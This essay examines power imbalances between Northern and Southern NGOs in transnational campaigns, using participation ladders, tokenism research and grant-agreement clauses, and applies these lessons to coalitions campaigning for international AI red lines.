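# Power between Northern and Southern NGOs in Transnational Campaigns, and Lessons for AI Campaigns

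## Northern and Southern NGOs, and how they campaign together

A non-governmental organisation (NGO) is a non-profit body, such as a charity, foundation or trade union, that pursues shared aims outside government. Some NGOs run clinics or distribute food, others press governments to ban a weapon or cancel a debt, and large ones such as Oxfam do both. NGOs that campaign in several countries at once usually need partners there, but the partners seldom have equal power. Those from rich countries tend to have the money and contacts, and to make the final decision on what the campaign demands. Researchers have criticised this imbalance since the early 1980s, mostly in development aid. It now matters to organisations campaigning for international limits on dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), because they too want partners around the world.

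"Global North" and "Global South" are loose names for the richer, historically dominant countries and the poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones. *Power and its discontents*, a survey study by Banks, Bukenya and colleagues published in December 2025, defines Northern NGOs as those headquartered in the Global North and Southern NGOs as those headquartered in the Global South. Among the NGOs that responded, 57% of Northern ones had annual budgets above US$5 million, compared with 16% of Southern ones. Most respondents in both groups (77% of Northern and 71% of Southern) called relations between the two groups unequal. Both rated their own partnerships more favourably, Northern respondents significantly more so. The survey went out through NGO mailing lists and drew heavily on Ghana, Uganda, Britain and the Netherlands, so it probably over-represents people who already cared about the question.

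### Where the headquarters test gets difficult

The main advantage of the definition is that anyone can check where an organisation has its headquarters. But people want to know who holds the money and who makes the decisions, and location is only a proxy for that.

Oxfam's national members are legally independent, so it is best to classify them as Northern or Southern one at a time. Oxfam GB is Northern and Oxfam India is Southern. The international secretariat, which coordinates the members' work, is Southern by address, but 14 of the 22 members are in rich Northern countries. In 2016 the secretariat announced that it would move from Oxford to Nairobi, partly to "strengthen Southern voices within its decision-making", as its director put it in Civil Society's *Oxfam International to move headquarters to Nairobi* (2016). It is now based there, and six of the eleven members of the international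 board come from the Global South, but Oxfam's *How we are organized* also lists the secretariat as a foundation registered in the Netherlands. The national members together decide on constitutional changes and on how much each pays towards the global organisation.

Aid officials needed a stricter rule to count the extra money that governments had promised to local organisations. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), a forum in which UN agencies and NGO networks coordinate humanitarian work, set one out in its *Definitions Paper* (2018). Under this rule, a national or local NGO must have its headquarters in the aid-receiving country where it works, and it must not be affiliated to an international NGO through shared finances, contracts or governance. An organisation that belongs to a network can still qualify if it raises its own money and governs itself. The Nairobi office of a British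 charity therefore does not count as local, even if every employee is Kenyan. Charter4Change, a coalition that presses for locally led aid, has joined two other networks in asking funders not to treat such offices as local.

A group of Somali doctors in London that pays for clinics in Somalia would be a Northern NGO if classified by headquarters, and the IASC would call it an international one. However, Global Mentoring Initiative's *Localisation & Globalisation* (2019), a commentary on a humanitarian conference, groups diaspora organisations with those from aid-receiving countries. The doctors may well understand Somalia better than any other Northern charity does. They can also approach British funders and members of parliament in person, which a clinic manager in Mogadishu cannot easily do. The headquarters test captures this access but not their knowledge of Somalia.

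An organisation in Beijing is Southern in the usual sense, though the label fits China awkwardly because the country is wealthy and has leading AI companies of its own. It is harder to say whether the organisation is an NGO. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compiles the main aid statistics, excludes any body with significant government-controlled participation or representation, according to its *Aid for Civil Society Organisations* (2025). Only some Chinese organisations would meet this test. Working with a government does not in itself disqualify an organisation. *From Transnational to Transcalar*, by the political scientists Pallas and Bloodgood in E-International Relations, cites Chinese NGOs that worked with their own government to influence global climate agreements.

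### One grant from Ottawa to northern Kenya

Suppose that Canada's foreign ministry pays for drought relief in Kenya. It signs an agreement with an NGO in Ottawa, which signs a second agreement with a Kenyan NGO. The ministry is the funder. The Ottawa NGO is the intermediary: it receives the funder's money and passes part of it on. Let the direct costs of the project, such as food, trucks and the wages of the people who distribute the food, come to C$1 million. The Kenyan NGO spends C$600,000 of this and the Ottawa NGO C$400,000. (These amounts are invented; the overhead rule that follows is real.)

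Both organisations also have overheads, the costs of management, administration and computer systems that belong to no single project. OECD's *Practical Guidelines for Supporting Locally Led Development* describes Canada's humanitarian guidelines, which cap the two NGOs' combined overhead at 7.5% of direct costs, here C$75,000. Canada's guidelines encourage the intermediary to pass on "an appropriate portion" but don't specify how much. If the two NGOs divide the overhead in line with their spending, the Kenyan one receives C$45,000 and the Ottawa one C$30,000. If the Ottawa NGO keeps it all, the Kenyan one carries out 60% of the project but has to pay its rent and its accountant's salary from other funds.

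The reports go in the opposite direction from the money. The Kenyan NGO accounts for its spending and results to the Ottawa NGO, which reports to the ministry, which answers to the Canadian parliament. Neither agreement necessarily requires anyone to report to the herders who received the food. The Kenyan NGO may also know little about how the organizations above it are funded. According to Development Initiatives' *Overhead cost allocation in the humanitarian sector*, intermediaries do not always tell local NGOs who the original funder is or how much overhead they themselves received, and some local NGOs get different overhead rates from two intermediaries with the same funder.

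An intermediary can be useful to a small organisation that may not want to build the accounting and audit systems a foreign ministry demands, or whose staff could be in danger under a repressive government if money came straight from abroad. The OECD guidelines accept both points and recommend that local organisations make an informed choice, but at present few of them can choose. Of the US$27.6 billion in aid that OECD donor governments sent to and through NGOs in 2023, NGOs based in donor countries received $17.7 billion, international NGOs $7.1 billion and NGOs based in developing countries $2.7 billion, just under a tenth. These figures count only first recipients, so the Southern figure leaves out any money that intermediaries later passed on. About nine-tenths of the total was for projects that the funders had initiated, and only $2.9 billion supported the NGOs' own programmes.

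The amounts have shrunk since 2023. The United States supplied $11.4 billion of that year's total, and nearly half of what went to NGOs based in developing countries. Overall US aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *International aid fell sharply in 2025, says OECD*. OECD's *The 5 largest DAC providers accounted for most of the decline* (2026) records a 35.8% fall in humanitarian aid from all the donor governments that year. Neither figure shows whether the Southern share has risen or fallen.

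### The boomerang

In a transnational campaign, groups in several countries press for the same change. Studies of such campaigns usually start from a model that the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink published in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). For example, fishing families might want their government to stop an oil company from polluting a bay, but the ministry ignores them and the courts will not hear them. They turn to an environmental NGO abroad, which takes the case to its own government or to an international institution such as the World Bank, which then presses the families' government. Keck and Sikkink called this pattern a boomerang because the demand leaves the country and comes back with more force.

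The families gain allies but lose some control. The foreign NGO can decide whether to take the case, how to describe it to people who have never seen the bay, and perhaps what settlement is good enough. Still, the families started the campaign, and they can object publicly if it goes in a direction they dislike.

Pallas and Bloodgood think that later researchers made the model too narrow. Many assumed that the blocked group must be Southern and the group helping it Northern, and paid little attention to the many Southern organisations that acted on international questions without a Northern partner. Without Northern help, Brazilian NGOs in Rio de Janeiro drew international attention to the damage done by the oil industry, and the foreign NGOs that came in later did so as peers. Vietnamese NGOs working on HIV/AIDS persuaded international donors to change their policies. Pallas and Bloodgood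 expect more of this as Southern NGOs grow more capable and form networks with one another. They also report that the role of Northern NGOs has declined partly because governments in Egypt, Ethiopia, India and elsewhere have restricted foreign funding, and some organisations that depended on it have closed. Their cases show that Southern NGOs can lead, but it is harder to say how often they do, and most of the examples come from middle-income countries with fairly strong organisations.

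*Inverting the Boomerang* (Pallas, 2017) describes campaigns that run the other way round. International NGOs that are blocked at the international level start a campaign themselves and then bring in local partners. People tend to see an ordinary boomerang campaign as representing local interests because local activists requested it. Nobody in the South requests an inverse campaign, so the NGOs need some other basis for claiming to represent local interests.

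### Lukes's three faces of power

People can agree that Northern NGOs have more power but mean different things by "power". In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three views of power, which later writers often call its three faces.

On the first view, power means winning open disagreements. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied New Haven this way, going through decisions one by one and recording whose proposals succeeded and whose failed. Banks and colleagues give an NGO example from Sri Lanka, where local NGOs faced threats of closure unless they turned to protecting indigenous knowledge rights, a priority donors had imposed. Both sides knew what they wanted, and an observer could compare the NGOs' plans before and after.

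Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to Dahl that the powerful may never need to win a vote if they can keep awkward questions from coming up, which is the second face of power. Earlier research reviewed by Banks and colleagues found that Northern NGOs set the rules for decision-making on their own and left Southern partners little room to challenge them. A Southern partner might then vote freely on a workshop's programme, while the question of how to divide the budget never comes up at a meeting. Dahl's method would not reveal this. A researcher has to look for complaints that people hold but do not raise, and Southern NGOs that fear for their grants have good reason to keep quiet in front of a Northern partner.

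Lukes himself added the third face of power, which prevents people from forming a complaint by "shaping their perceptions, cognitions and preferences" so that they accept their position as natural or see no alternative. Banks and colleagues see an example in Northern NGOs, which they say discuss how to be better partners but not whether their role as intermediaries should end. In the same survey, however, 36% of Southern respondents prioritized changes to the funding system, including direct access to money without a Northern NGO in between. They would be unlikely to ask for this if they took the intermediary for granted. The second face seems to describe their situation better, because they have a grievance but it is missing from the agenda.

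The third face is hard to establish because the observer has to claim that people would want something else if nobody had shaped their wishes. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl, thought this made the theory impossible to disprove, since any disagreement from the people concerned could be taken as a sign that their wishes had been shaped. Lukes replied that claims about people's real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. He later corrected himself on two points that matter for NGOs. First, power is a capacity, so a Northern NGO that could end a grant has power over its partner even if it never threatens to. Second, someone can be powerful by advancing other people's interests, so the fact that someone has power does not show whether they use it badly.

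### AI red lines and the need for Southern support

AI risk coalitions are groups of organisations that campaign together for limits on dangerous AI. They often demand "red lines", which *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society article on the OECD's AI policy website, defines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain AI uses and behaviours. A ban on a use restricts what people may do with a system, such as mass surveillance in public spaces, while a ban on a behaviour restricts the system itself, whatever its user asks for. Developers would have to show before release that a system will refuse to help make a biological weapon, for example, or will not copy itself without human approval. According to the article, many developers probably could not show this for current language models, and some lines are hard to draw because behaviours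 such as "power-seeking" are much vaguer than self-copying. In September 2025 one such campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026.

The article argues that national rules are not enough because the harm from AI crosses borders and countries competing for leadership are tempted to lower their standards. It adds that AI needs public trust, which binding limits would help to build. Most countries are in the Global South, so a worldwide agreement needs many Southern governments to sign and enforce it. Brazil's AI bill, which proposed bans on social scoring and autonomous weapons, suggests that at least some of them have their own views on what the limits should be. The need for Southern governments to take part is clearest for prohibited uses, since a police force almost anywhere can buy a surveillance system.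 For prohibited behaviours, one could argue that the few countries with leading developers, above all the United States and China, should agree first and the rest can follow. That would be quicker, but developers would still have somewhere to move to, and most of the world would be expected to accept rules it had no part in writing. Southern NGOs can help to win over their own governments. But if a coalition settles its demands in the North and only then looks for Southern NGOs, it is following Pallas's inverse boomerang and will have to explain to those NGOs why they should endorse its campaign.

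## Tokenism, endorsement and decision: how to tell them apart

A Southern NGO whose name appears under a campaign's open letter may have helped to write it, commented on a draft, or first seen it on the day of signing. The published list of signatories looks the same in all these cases. The way to tell them apart is to ask what the NGO could have changed. Most of the useful work on this question comes from outside NGO campaigns, and the meaning of "token" varies across it.

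### Where Arnstein puts tokenism

The best-known answer is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She had advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and thought officials used "participation" to mean very different things. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power residents have over the final plan.

On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or correct their behaviour. Arnstein does not count either as participation. On the next three, which she calls tokenism, officials tell residents about a plan (informing), ask for their opinions (consultation), or give a few of them seats on a board but keep the right to decide (placation). Only the top three rungs give residents real power. In a partnership, residents share decisions with officials under rules that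 neither side can change alone. With delegated power they hold most of the seats or a veto, and under citizen control they run the programme.

In campaigns, tokenism usually means including people visibly without giving them influence over the outcome. Arnstein's category is slightly wider because it includes placation, where she accepts that residents begin to have some influence.

Her lowest rung includes endorsements from people who don't know what they are signing. For example, organisers ask a neighbourhood council to sign a proposal for a new service centre but describe it only in general terms. After the centre opens, the members discover that it just refers people to the existing agencies across town. A campaign that shows its signatories the full text does better, but if it accepts no comments, it only reaches the rung she calls "informing".

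Endorsement can also give people power if the organisers need it badly enough. Philadelphia's officials took a finished Model Cities application of more than 400 pages to a hastily called meeting of community leaders and asked for their support. The leaders protested, and one threatened to mobilise the neighbourhood against the application. The officials allowed a couple of weeks for changes, and the residents returned with a new section on their own role, which the city adopted word for word. Their organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and over $20,000 a month, partly to hire its own staff. The city's planning agency also had to resolve its differences with them before sending any plan to the city council, though the council kept the final veto. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but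 one of those, residents had to demand it angrily.

### What each side wants from participation

Arnstein ranks participation by how much power people get, but says less about why they take part. Sarah White, in *Depoliticising development* (1996), distinguishes four forms of participation by what organisers and participants each hope to gain.

In nominal participation, the organisers want legitimacy and the participants want to be included. Zambian government departments set up women's groups partly to show that they had popular support. Many members rarely came to meetings but stayed registered in case a loan became available. In instrumental participation, villagers might provide free labour for a school, which saves the funder money but takes up the villagers' working time. Representative participation gives people a voice in the project itself. In White's example, Bangladeshi fishing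 families negotiated with an NGO over how their co-operative would work. In transformative participation, the experience of making decisions changes what people think they can do. Families in the Philippines who had learned to run a co-operative shop later boycotted a presidential election because the mayor told them how to vote and would not answer their questions.

White expects most projects to mix several of these forms and to change over time, so the forms are not steps on a ladder. The organisers of a meeting and the people they invite may also want different forms of participation from it. White describes NGO leaders in Bangladesh whom official agencies have invited to discuss a plan. If the leaders stay away, they cannot complain that nobody considered the poor. If they go, their names will be on the list of experts consulted, even if the plan does not change. The leaders want representative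 participation, while the agencies want nominal participation. A Southern NGO invited to a global campaign's "consultation" may face the same choice.

### Kanter's tokens

In sociology, "token" can simply mean a member of a small minority. Rosabeth Kanter developed this meaning in *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), based on a company with 20 women in a sales force of 300. She applied the term to members of a minority that makes up no more than about 15% of a group. *Tokens in the Tower* (Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues, 2006) summarises the effects she described. Tokens attract attention and feel pressure to perform, the majority exaggerates how different they are, and colleagues treat them as examples of their category. Kanter thought their situation would improve as the minority grew.

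By this measure, a lone Southern member on a board of ten is a token even if she holds a veto, while five Southern members on the same board are not tokens even if a Northern secretariat makes every decision in advance. A headcount therefore cannot identify tokenism in Arnstein's sense.

Small numbers may not fully explain the effects Kanter described. Zimmer (1988) argues in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace* that power and status matter more. She reviews a study of schoolteachers in which tokens suffered only if they came from a lower-status group than their colleagues. Hewstone and colleagues likewise conclude that the effects are strongest for low-status groups, and that a growing minority can meet more hostility until it reaches about 30–40%. In their own study of academics, however, both men and women saw women as more similar to one another than men were, especially where there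 were very few women. If NGO boards work similarly, a lone Southern member will probably have to give "the Southern view" on everything. Adding two more Southern members might help with that, but it would not necessarily give any of them a say over the budget.

### Scoring one decision at a time

A ladder designed for NGO partnerships appears in Greijn and Elbers (2020), *Power Awareness Tool*, a guide from Partos, the membership body for Dutch development organisations. It defines power as the ability to influence the outcomes of decision-making, and has five steps:

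- 0, exclusion: the partner does not hear about the decision.
- 1, informing: the partner hears about it but has no say.
- 2, consulting: the partner gives its views before others decide.
- 3, partnership: the partner decides together with others.
- 4, deciding: the partner makes the final decision.

Partners give a separate score to each decision, such as what to lobby for or who will represent them internationally. This suits campaigns well, because an NGO may fully control its national launch and still learn the global demands by email.

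The 2020 version also adds up each partner's scores, though Greijn and Elbers warn that the total can mislead. Suppose one NGO decides on the venue, the logo and the newsletter but is only informed about the campaign's demands, which gives it a score of 13. Another decides on the demands and is only informed about the rest. It scores 7, but most people would rather be the second NGO. Also, if one partner reaches the top step by making the final decision, no other partner can get beyond consulting.

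### What counts as a decision role

A partner has a decision role if its choice can change the outcome on a named question without the partner having to leave.

The question has to be named because a partner can have a decision role on one matter and none on another. "Choice" rules out advice that others are free to ignore, even if they follow it. In Denver, according to Arnstein, planners wanted to offer residents consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. It would be unfair to call this tokenism, since the residents changed the plan, but they did not have a decision role because the planners could have said no.

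The last part of the definition excludes power that comes only from leaving. Almost any partner can resign, and resigning can be effective, but a partner can usually do it only once and then has no further say.

Three tests help to apply the definition:

- **Outcome:** Could the partner's choice have changed the outcome? It need not have done so in practice. A board member who loses a vote by eight to one still had a decision role if the other eight might have split. If those eight always vote together, her vote is a formality.
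- **Agenda:** Could the partner put a question on the agenda? This is a test for Lukes's second face of power.
- **Refusal:** Could the partner refuse without losing its grant or its place?

A partner that passes the outcome and refusal tests has a decision role on the question concerned. The agenda test shows how much that role matters, because whoever chooses which questions the partner decides can leave the important ones to someone else.

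### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Outcome | Agenda | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group signs an unchanged letter that it fully agrees with | No | No | Usually yes |
| A comment period alters only the wording | No, organisers choose which comments to accept | Can suggest, not require | Usually yes |
| A Southern co-chair works from an agenda that the secretariat writes | Yes, if the co-chair has a real vote on the listed items | No | Depends on who funds the co-chair |
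| A Southern national works in a Northern head office | Depends on the job; Southern partners gain no vote | Depends on the job | Depends on the employer |
| A partner holds a veto that it dares not use | Only on paper | Not through the veto | No |

**The letter.** The group gets the text it wanted, so it may feel well represented. But it would have received the same text if it had disagreed. It decided only whether its name appeared. This is endorsement-only participation, a role limited to signing or publicly supporting a text that others have settled. The group's role would be more than endorsement if the organisers could not go ahead without it, as in Philadelphia, but most open letters can easily do without any one signatory.

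**The comment period.** If the organisers replace "developing countries" with "the Global Majority" but leave the demands and the deadline alone, they have consulted only on style. However, changing "should" to "must" also alters only the wording, and it could be the most important edit in the document. One should therefore look at which comments the organisers rejected and whether the commenters could appeal. Timing also matters because, as Arnstein notes, people who hear about a plan late have little opportunity to influence it.

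**The co-chair.** Most committees are glad to let a secretariat draft the agenda, so this alone is not a sign of tokenism. The co-chair passes the agenda test if they can add an item such as "how we divide the budget" and the committee votes on it. If the item keeps being postponed, the co-chair has a decision role only on matters that the secretariat is willing to discuss.

**The employee.** Northern NGOs often respond to criticism by diversifying their staff, which was among the changes to internal governance they mentioned most in the survey by Banks and colleagues. A campaign director from Ghana may have more influence over the campaign's demands than any partner organisation does. But she answers to the Northern NGO's board, and her appointment doesn't give an NGO in Accra a vote. Arnstein thought that hiring could occur on any of her eight rungs, depending on the motive. Some mayors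 privately boasted that they hired militant Black leaders to silence them and destroy their credibility in their own communities. Other employers hire people for what they know, which is a good reason but still gives partner organisations no role in decisions.

Outsiders can't easily tell why a partner has never used its veto. It may be afraid to, or it may not have needed to because others drop any proposal it would block. Drafts that changed after the partner objected would suggest the second explanation. Fear is more likely if the partner's money comes from the organisation whose plans it would veto, though this is not decisive. The Philadelphia residents received a monthly payment from the planning agency whose plans they could hold up, but they also had the backing of a federation of neighbourhood groups, which a small NGO with one foreign grant does not. Greijn and Elbers similarly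 observe that strong local NGOs with several funders can negotiate.

### Is it wrong to ask only for a signature?

Endorsement-only participation can be honest. A signature shows a government that an organisation supports a demand, whoever wrote it. Reading and approving a two-page letter might take an afternoon, while drafting one jointly could take weeks of calls, often at inconvenient hours and in somebody's second language, and a thousand organisations cannot all draft the same letter. A clinic network or a trade union with urgent work of its own may sensibly decide to spend only the afternoon on AI policy.

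White gives this view some support. She criticises the common assumption that more participation always benefits people. They have other uses for their time, including leisure, and some attend only because they do not trust anyone to represent them if they stay away. A busy group that trusts a campaign's drafters might reasonably be glad to skip the meetings.

The main objection is to how organisers use the signatures. If a campaign calls its letter the joint position of 200 organisations from 60 countries, a diplomat may conclude that Southern groups shaped the demands and that any Southern objections have been dealt with. If only five people in London and San Francisco wrote it, both conclusions are wrong. The signatories may also have to defend at home a text they had no power to correct. Organisers could avoid most of these problems with almost no effort by stating who wrote the text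 and who endorsed it.

A second objection, which honest labelling does not answer, is that groups may prefer to sign because they expect nothing better. White argues that the Zambian women's limited involvement was not a free choice, because they had little time and had learned from experience not to expect much from government departments. The same could be true of an NGO that has spent days commenting on drafts and seen none of its comments adopted. A campaign can check this by offering groups a paid drafting role before the text exists. Without that offer, it has little evidence about what they prefer, but if they still choose only to sign, it seems fair to accept that as their preference.

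A campaign can fairly ask only for a signature, but it is wrong to present signatories as authors. Endorsements alone are not enough to support a claim that the campaign's demands come from the Global South.

### Is a higher rung always better?

Arnstein's ladder implies that participants should seek more power. Tritter and McCallum, in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement* (2006), object to this in health care, where policymakers had used the ladder as a reference point for 35 years. They argue that her sole emphasis on power undermines the potential of user involvement. A patient may know better than any doctor what a treatment is like to live with, but not want to run the hospital. Similarly, an NGO that has documented how its local police use facial recognition might want to contribute that knowledge and leave the treaty language to lawyers.

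Arnstein wanted residents to have more power, although her ladder can be used simply to measure how much they have. She also set out the opponents' case that community control was more expensive and less efficient, split up public services, and let opportunists exploit their neighbours. She took these arguments seriously but answered that, according to advocates of community control, every other way of ending residents' mistreatment had failed. This is a good reason to try community control, but it does not show that it will work. She could point to a few promising experiments, most of them very new.

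She also lists the objection that residents might gain control without enough money to succeed, which applies directly to NGOs. A Northern NGO that gives its partner full authority over a regional campaign but no budget for staff has moved the partner to the top rung and may have left it worse off.

Partos' *Power Awareness Tool 2.0* (2024) lets partners choose their own rungs. They score how they make a decision now, and if any of them is not content with it, they discuss what score each partner should have. In the guide's example, one of six partners has been choosing the programme's evaluators alone. It moves down from deciding to partnership, and three others move up to join it. A fifth partner rises only from informing to consulting, and the last from exclusion to informing. This seems sensible, since not everyone needs a vote on evaluators. Letting partners choose their rungs also makes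 room for decisions that cannot wait. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, accepts that shared governance is slow and costly, but warns that some decisions only seem urgent to the people implementing them.

Partners agree on the desired scores in a meeting where their funder may be present, so a partner that fears for its grant may ask for less than it wants. When Partos surveyed users of the first version, 67% reported no friction afterwards and 18% reported some. Partos offers this to reassure Dutch NGOs that worry about damaging their partnerships. White would be less reassured, because she expects a real shift in power to cause some conflict and is suspicious when there is none. The figures could mean that the partners agreed or that some kept quiet. One organisation has already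 let partners score the current situation through an online survey. Organisations could easily ask for desired scores in the same way, anonymously and before the meeting.

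## How the rules of a partnership distribute power

Partners can agree to share decisions and still be bound by a grant agreement that leaves them few decisions to share. Ashman, in *Strengthening North-South Partnerships for Sustainable Development* (2001), traces the ideal of partnership to a 1986 conference, where Southern NGO leaders and Northern colleagues called for an end to donor-recipient relations. Northern NGOs then spent years on new policy statements and staff workshops. In surveys from 1998, most US NGOs said they had given their Southern partners significant influence, but most Southern leaders said they had little. Bad faith might explain some of this gap, but two theories about organisations suggest that the gap would exist even if both sides acted in good faith.

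### Dependence and delegation

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the first theory, resource dependence, in 1978. *NGOs, Foreign Donors, and Organizational Processes* (Rauh, 2010) applies it to Southern NGOs. One organisation depends on another to the extent that it needs a resource the other provides and has few other sources for it. How much it needs the resource depends on what share of its total resources comes from the exchange and whether it could function without it. A grant worth a tenth of an NGO's income may still be critical if it pays the NGO's only accountant.

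Resources include information and legitimacy as well as money, so Northern and Southern NGOs depend on each other. A Northern NGO needs local knowledge and a link to the people its projects are meant to help. But Southern NGOs are usually more dependent, probably because a new local partner is easier to find than a new grant. The theory predicts that an NGO with one funder will accept terms that an NGO with ten would refuse. However, Rauh cites research in Sierra Leone and Gambia in which NGOs with many donors lost time to their separate demands.

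In principal-agent theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent but cannot fully see what the agent does, so it asks for reports, numerical indicators and financial checks. A Northern NGO is often both an agent of its funder and a principal to its Southern partner. It may want an equal relationship but still impose controls because it has to account to its funder for the money. The theory predicts that controls will be tightest where the Northern NGO trusts its partner least, even if the partner is financially secure.

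Ashman objects that this theory lets the funder set all the conditions, even though Southern NGOs also contribute resources, such as relationships with communities, and must answer to those communities for what happens. This is a good objection to using the theory as a guide to how partners should behave, but it does not make the prediction wrong.

### Who writes the rules

*Corridors of Power*, by Elbers and Schulpen, compared three Northern NGOs and their partners in Ghana, India and Nicaragua to see how much influence the partnership rules left the Southern partners. All three agencies had made the rules without their partners, and each used similar rules for all its partners. The guide by Greijn and Elbers lists the main topics of decision in a partnership: the choice of partners, the programme's theme, target groups and strategy, the funding arrangements and the reporting requirements.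 A partner might have considerable influence over next month's activities but none over these topics.

The similarities and differences among the three agencies' rules matched those among their norms, values and beliefs. Money can explain why an agency is able to impose rules, but not why it chooses these particular ones. An agency's staff may also see the rules as ordinary good practice, which makes it easier to believe in equality while enforcing them.

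In day-to-day dealings, the agencies exercised power through rules even more than through financial incentives. This is plausible, because monthly threats to cut a grant would soon end a partnership, whereas an agency can require partners to fill in a reporting template every quarter without threatening them. But partners presumably fill in the template because a grant comes with it, so money could still be the main source of the agencies' power, even if they exercise it more through rules.

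Partnerships also have informal rules, which allow more flexibility, but whether a partner benefits depends on the project officer who interprets the rules and on how well the partner negotiates. An understanding officer may accept a late report, but a successor may not, and Ashman found that managers in US NGOs commonly moved on every two or three years. Changing one formal rule at a time may not help much either, because the rules overlap. For example, a partner that wins the right to choose its activities gains little if the old indicators still determine whether those activities count as a success.

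### Four partnerships that worked

Ashman's study covers four partnerships between US organisations and African NGOs, two in Kenya and two in Ethiopia. Two of the partnerships were about ten years old, and the others were about two years old. The US organisations had volunteered for the study and considered at least three of the four partnerships particularly good examples. All four were achieving their stated development goals.

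US staff compared their partnerships to a rowing crew or the two wheels of a bicycle, while most of the African leaders chose images such as parent and child or husband and wife. Two of them anticipated a "graduation" or a "divorce". The African leaders valued the money and technical support, and most considered their partner better than other donors. Their complaints were about contracts and procedures.

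Ashman traces the obstacle to the US organisations' systems for financial and management control, which they had built to satisfy donors and boards and then applied to partners. Staff assumed that these systems were difficult or impossible to change. Some requirements came from US law or from the funder, but the organisations added others, which were sometimes stricter than the funder's. In both partnerships with child sponsorship agencies, accounting and administrative staff resisted carrying out the signed agreement. The country director overruled them in one partnership, but in the other, the African NGO waited so long for money and equipment that its programme suffered.

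Four cases are too few to show how common this is. But the US side had put these partnerships forward as successes, so its less successful ones were probably no more equal.

### One agreement, clause by clause

In the invented example of a Canadian grant for drought relief, suppose that the agreement between an NGO in Ottawa and an NGO in Kenya contains the five clauses below. The clauses are also invented, but several resemble terms that Ashman describes, or practices that *Doing the 'Donor Dance'* (Nwaneri and Szent-Iványi, 2025) reports from a Nigerian peacebuilding project.

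1. Partner selection: the Ottawa NGO chooses a partner that has written financial policies, and approves any subcontractor.
2. Reporting: the Kenyan NGO reports every quarter in the Ottawa NGO's format, and receives its next instalment after the Ottawa NGO approves the report.
3. Audit: the Ottawa NGO may inspect the Kenyan NGO's accounts at any time, and all purchases follow Ottawa's procedures.
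4. Publicity: project materials carry the Ottawa NGO's logo, and the Kenyan NGO needs permission to speak to the press.
5. Termination: the agreement lasts one year, and the Ottawa NGO may end it with 30 days' notice. It owns the vehicles and computers, while the Kenyan NGO is liable for any wrongdoing in the project.

The Ottawa NGO has already used the first clause to screen candidates by the time the Kenyan NGO reads it. A herders' association that knows every well in the district but has no finance manual is excluded before anyone considers what it knows. The successful candidate probably also joins after the main design decisions have been made. In the Nigerian project, the Northern NGO had a clear concept when it advertised for local partners, who mostly fine-tuned the design.

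The reporting format determines what counts as success. If the Kenyan NGO has to report how many families received food, its report will not show that it persuaded two villages to share a well, even if that did more good. Many funders require a logframe, a table that links planned activities to expected results and numerical indicators. Rauh draws on a large study of British funders and African NGOs by Wallace, Bornstein and Chapman, in which one NGO director admitted that staff without time to consult people had "cooked up assumptions" about them. Another NGO explained that NGOs could impress funders by setting targets lower than they could achieve. The format limits the Kenyan NGO's freedom and may not give the Ottawa NGO accurate information. The clause also makes payment depend on approval but sets no deadline for the Ottawa NGO. One of Ashman's Kenyan NGOs had made promises to villages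 but could not make its US partner release resources on time.

Under the audit clause, the Ottawa NGO can inspect the Kenyan NGO, but the Kenyan NGO has no right to see what the Ottawa NGO spends on its own office. The rule on purchases can extend to everyday decisions. One of the Nigerian NGOs had no procurement policy, so it had to follow the Northern NGO's, and its staff recalled being told which vendors, hotels and transport companies to use. *Friend or Patron?*, a study of NGOs and donors in three regions of Ghana, sets out a serious argument for such controls: unequal access to money invites patronage and corruption, so formal rules are necessary. It also found that friendships and personal contacts helped NGOs and donors work together, so an NGO without friends in the donor's office might reasonably prefer strict rules.

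The publicity clause affects who gets the next grant, though it looks like the least important one. In Nigeria, workshop displays carried only the Northern NGO's logo. Villagers who had mostly dealt with local staff said the Northern NGO ran the project, and the final evaluation did not mention either Nigerian NGO. The clause would matter even more in a campaign, because it determines who explains the demands to journalists.

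The termination clause weakens the partner's other rights. All four of Ashman's African NGOs found their contracts of one to three years too short to achieve much, and none could be sure of the conditions for renewal. One had to sign one-year contracts with its US partner and five-year contracts with its government, so it carried the risk that the US partner would not renew before the government contract ended. An NGO in this position could object to the reporting format, but its partner would decide on renewal a few months later. It would probably fail the refusal test for a decision role. The Ottawa NGO might reply that it cannot promise money that the ministry has not yet promised to it. That justifies a short contract, but not the rule that only one side can end it early or own the computers.

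In one of Ashman's Ethiopian cases, the partners did without most of this. They discussed their interests at both offices before writing anything down, signed a memorandum of understanding instead of a contract, and negotiated the reporting guidelines together. The US organisation encouraged its partner to keep the money in bank accounts near the communities, and expected some financial mistakes while people learned. The US organisation's draft included its standard liability clause, but the donor told it to remove the clause because it would hinder trust. So an agreement can be much more equal and still satisfy a donor. However, the African NGO got these terms because the organisations above it in the chain were willing to offer them.

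### Two NGOs in one Nigerian project

Southern NGOs also act on their own behalf rather than only waiting for a generous donor. Nwaneri and Szent-Iványi examined what they can do, using the case of a project that tried to reduce violence between farmers and herders in 19 Nigerian communities from 2012 to 2016. A European donor agency funded the $5.44 million project, and a large Northern NGO ran it with two Nigerian NGOs. The study draws on project documents and 13 interviews from 2022 and 2023, six with staff of the three NGOs, five with community leaders and two with experts from other Nigerian NGOs.

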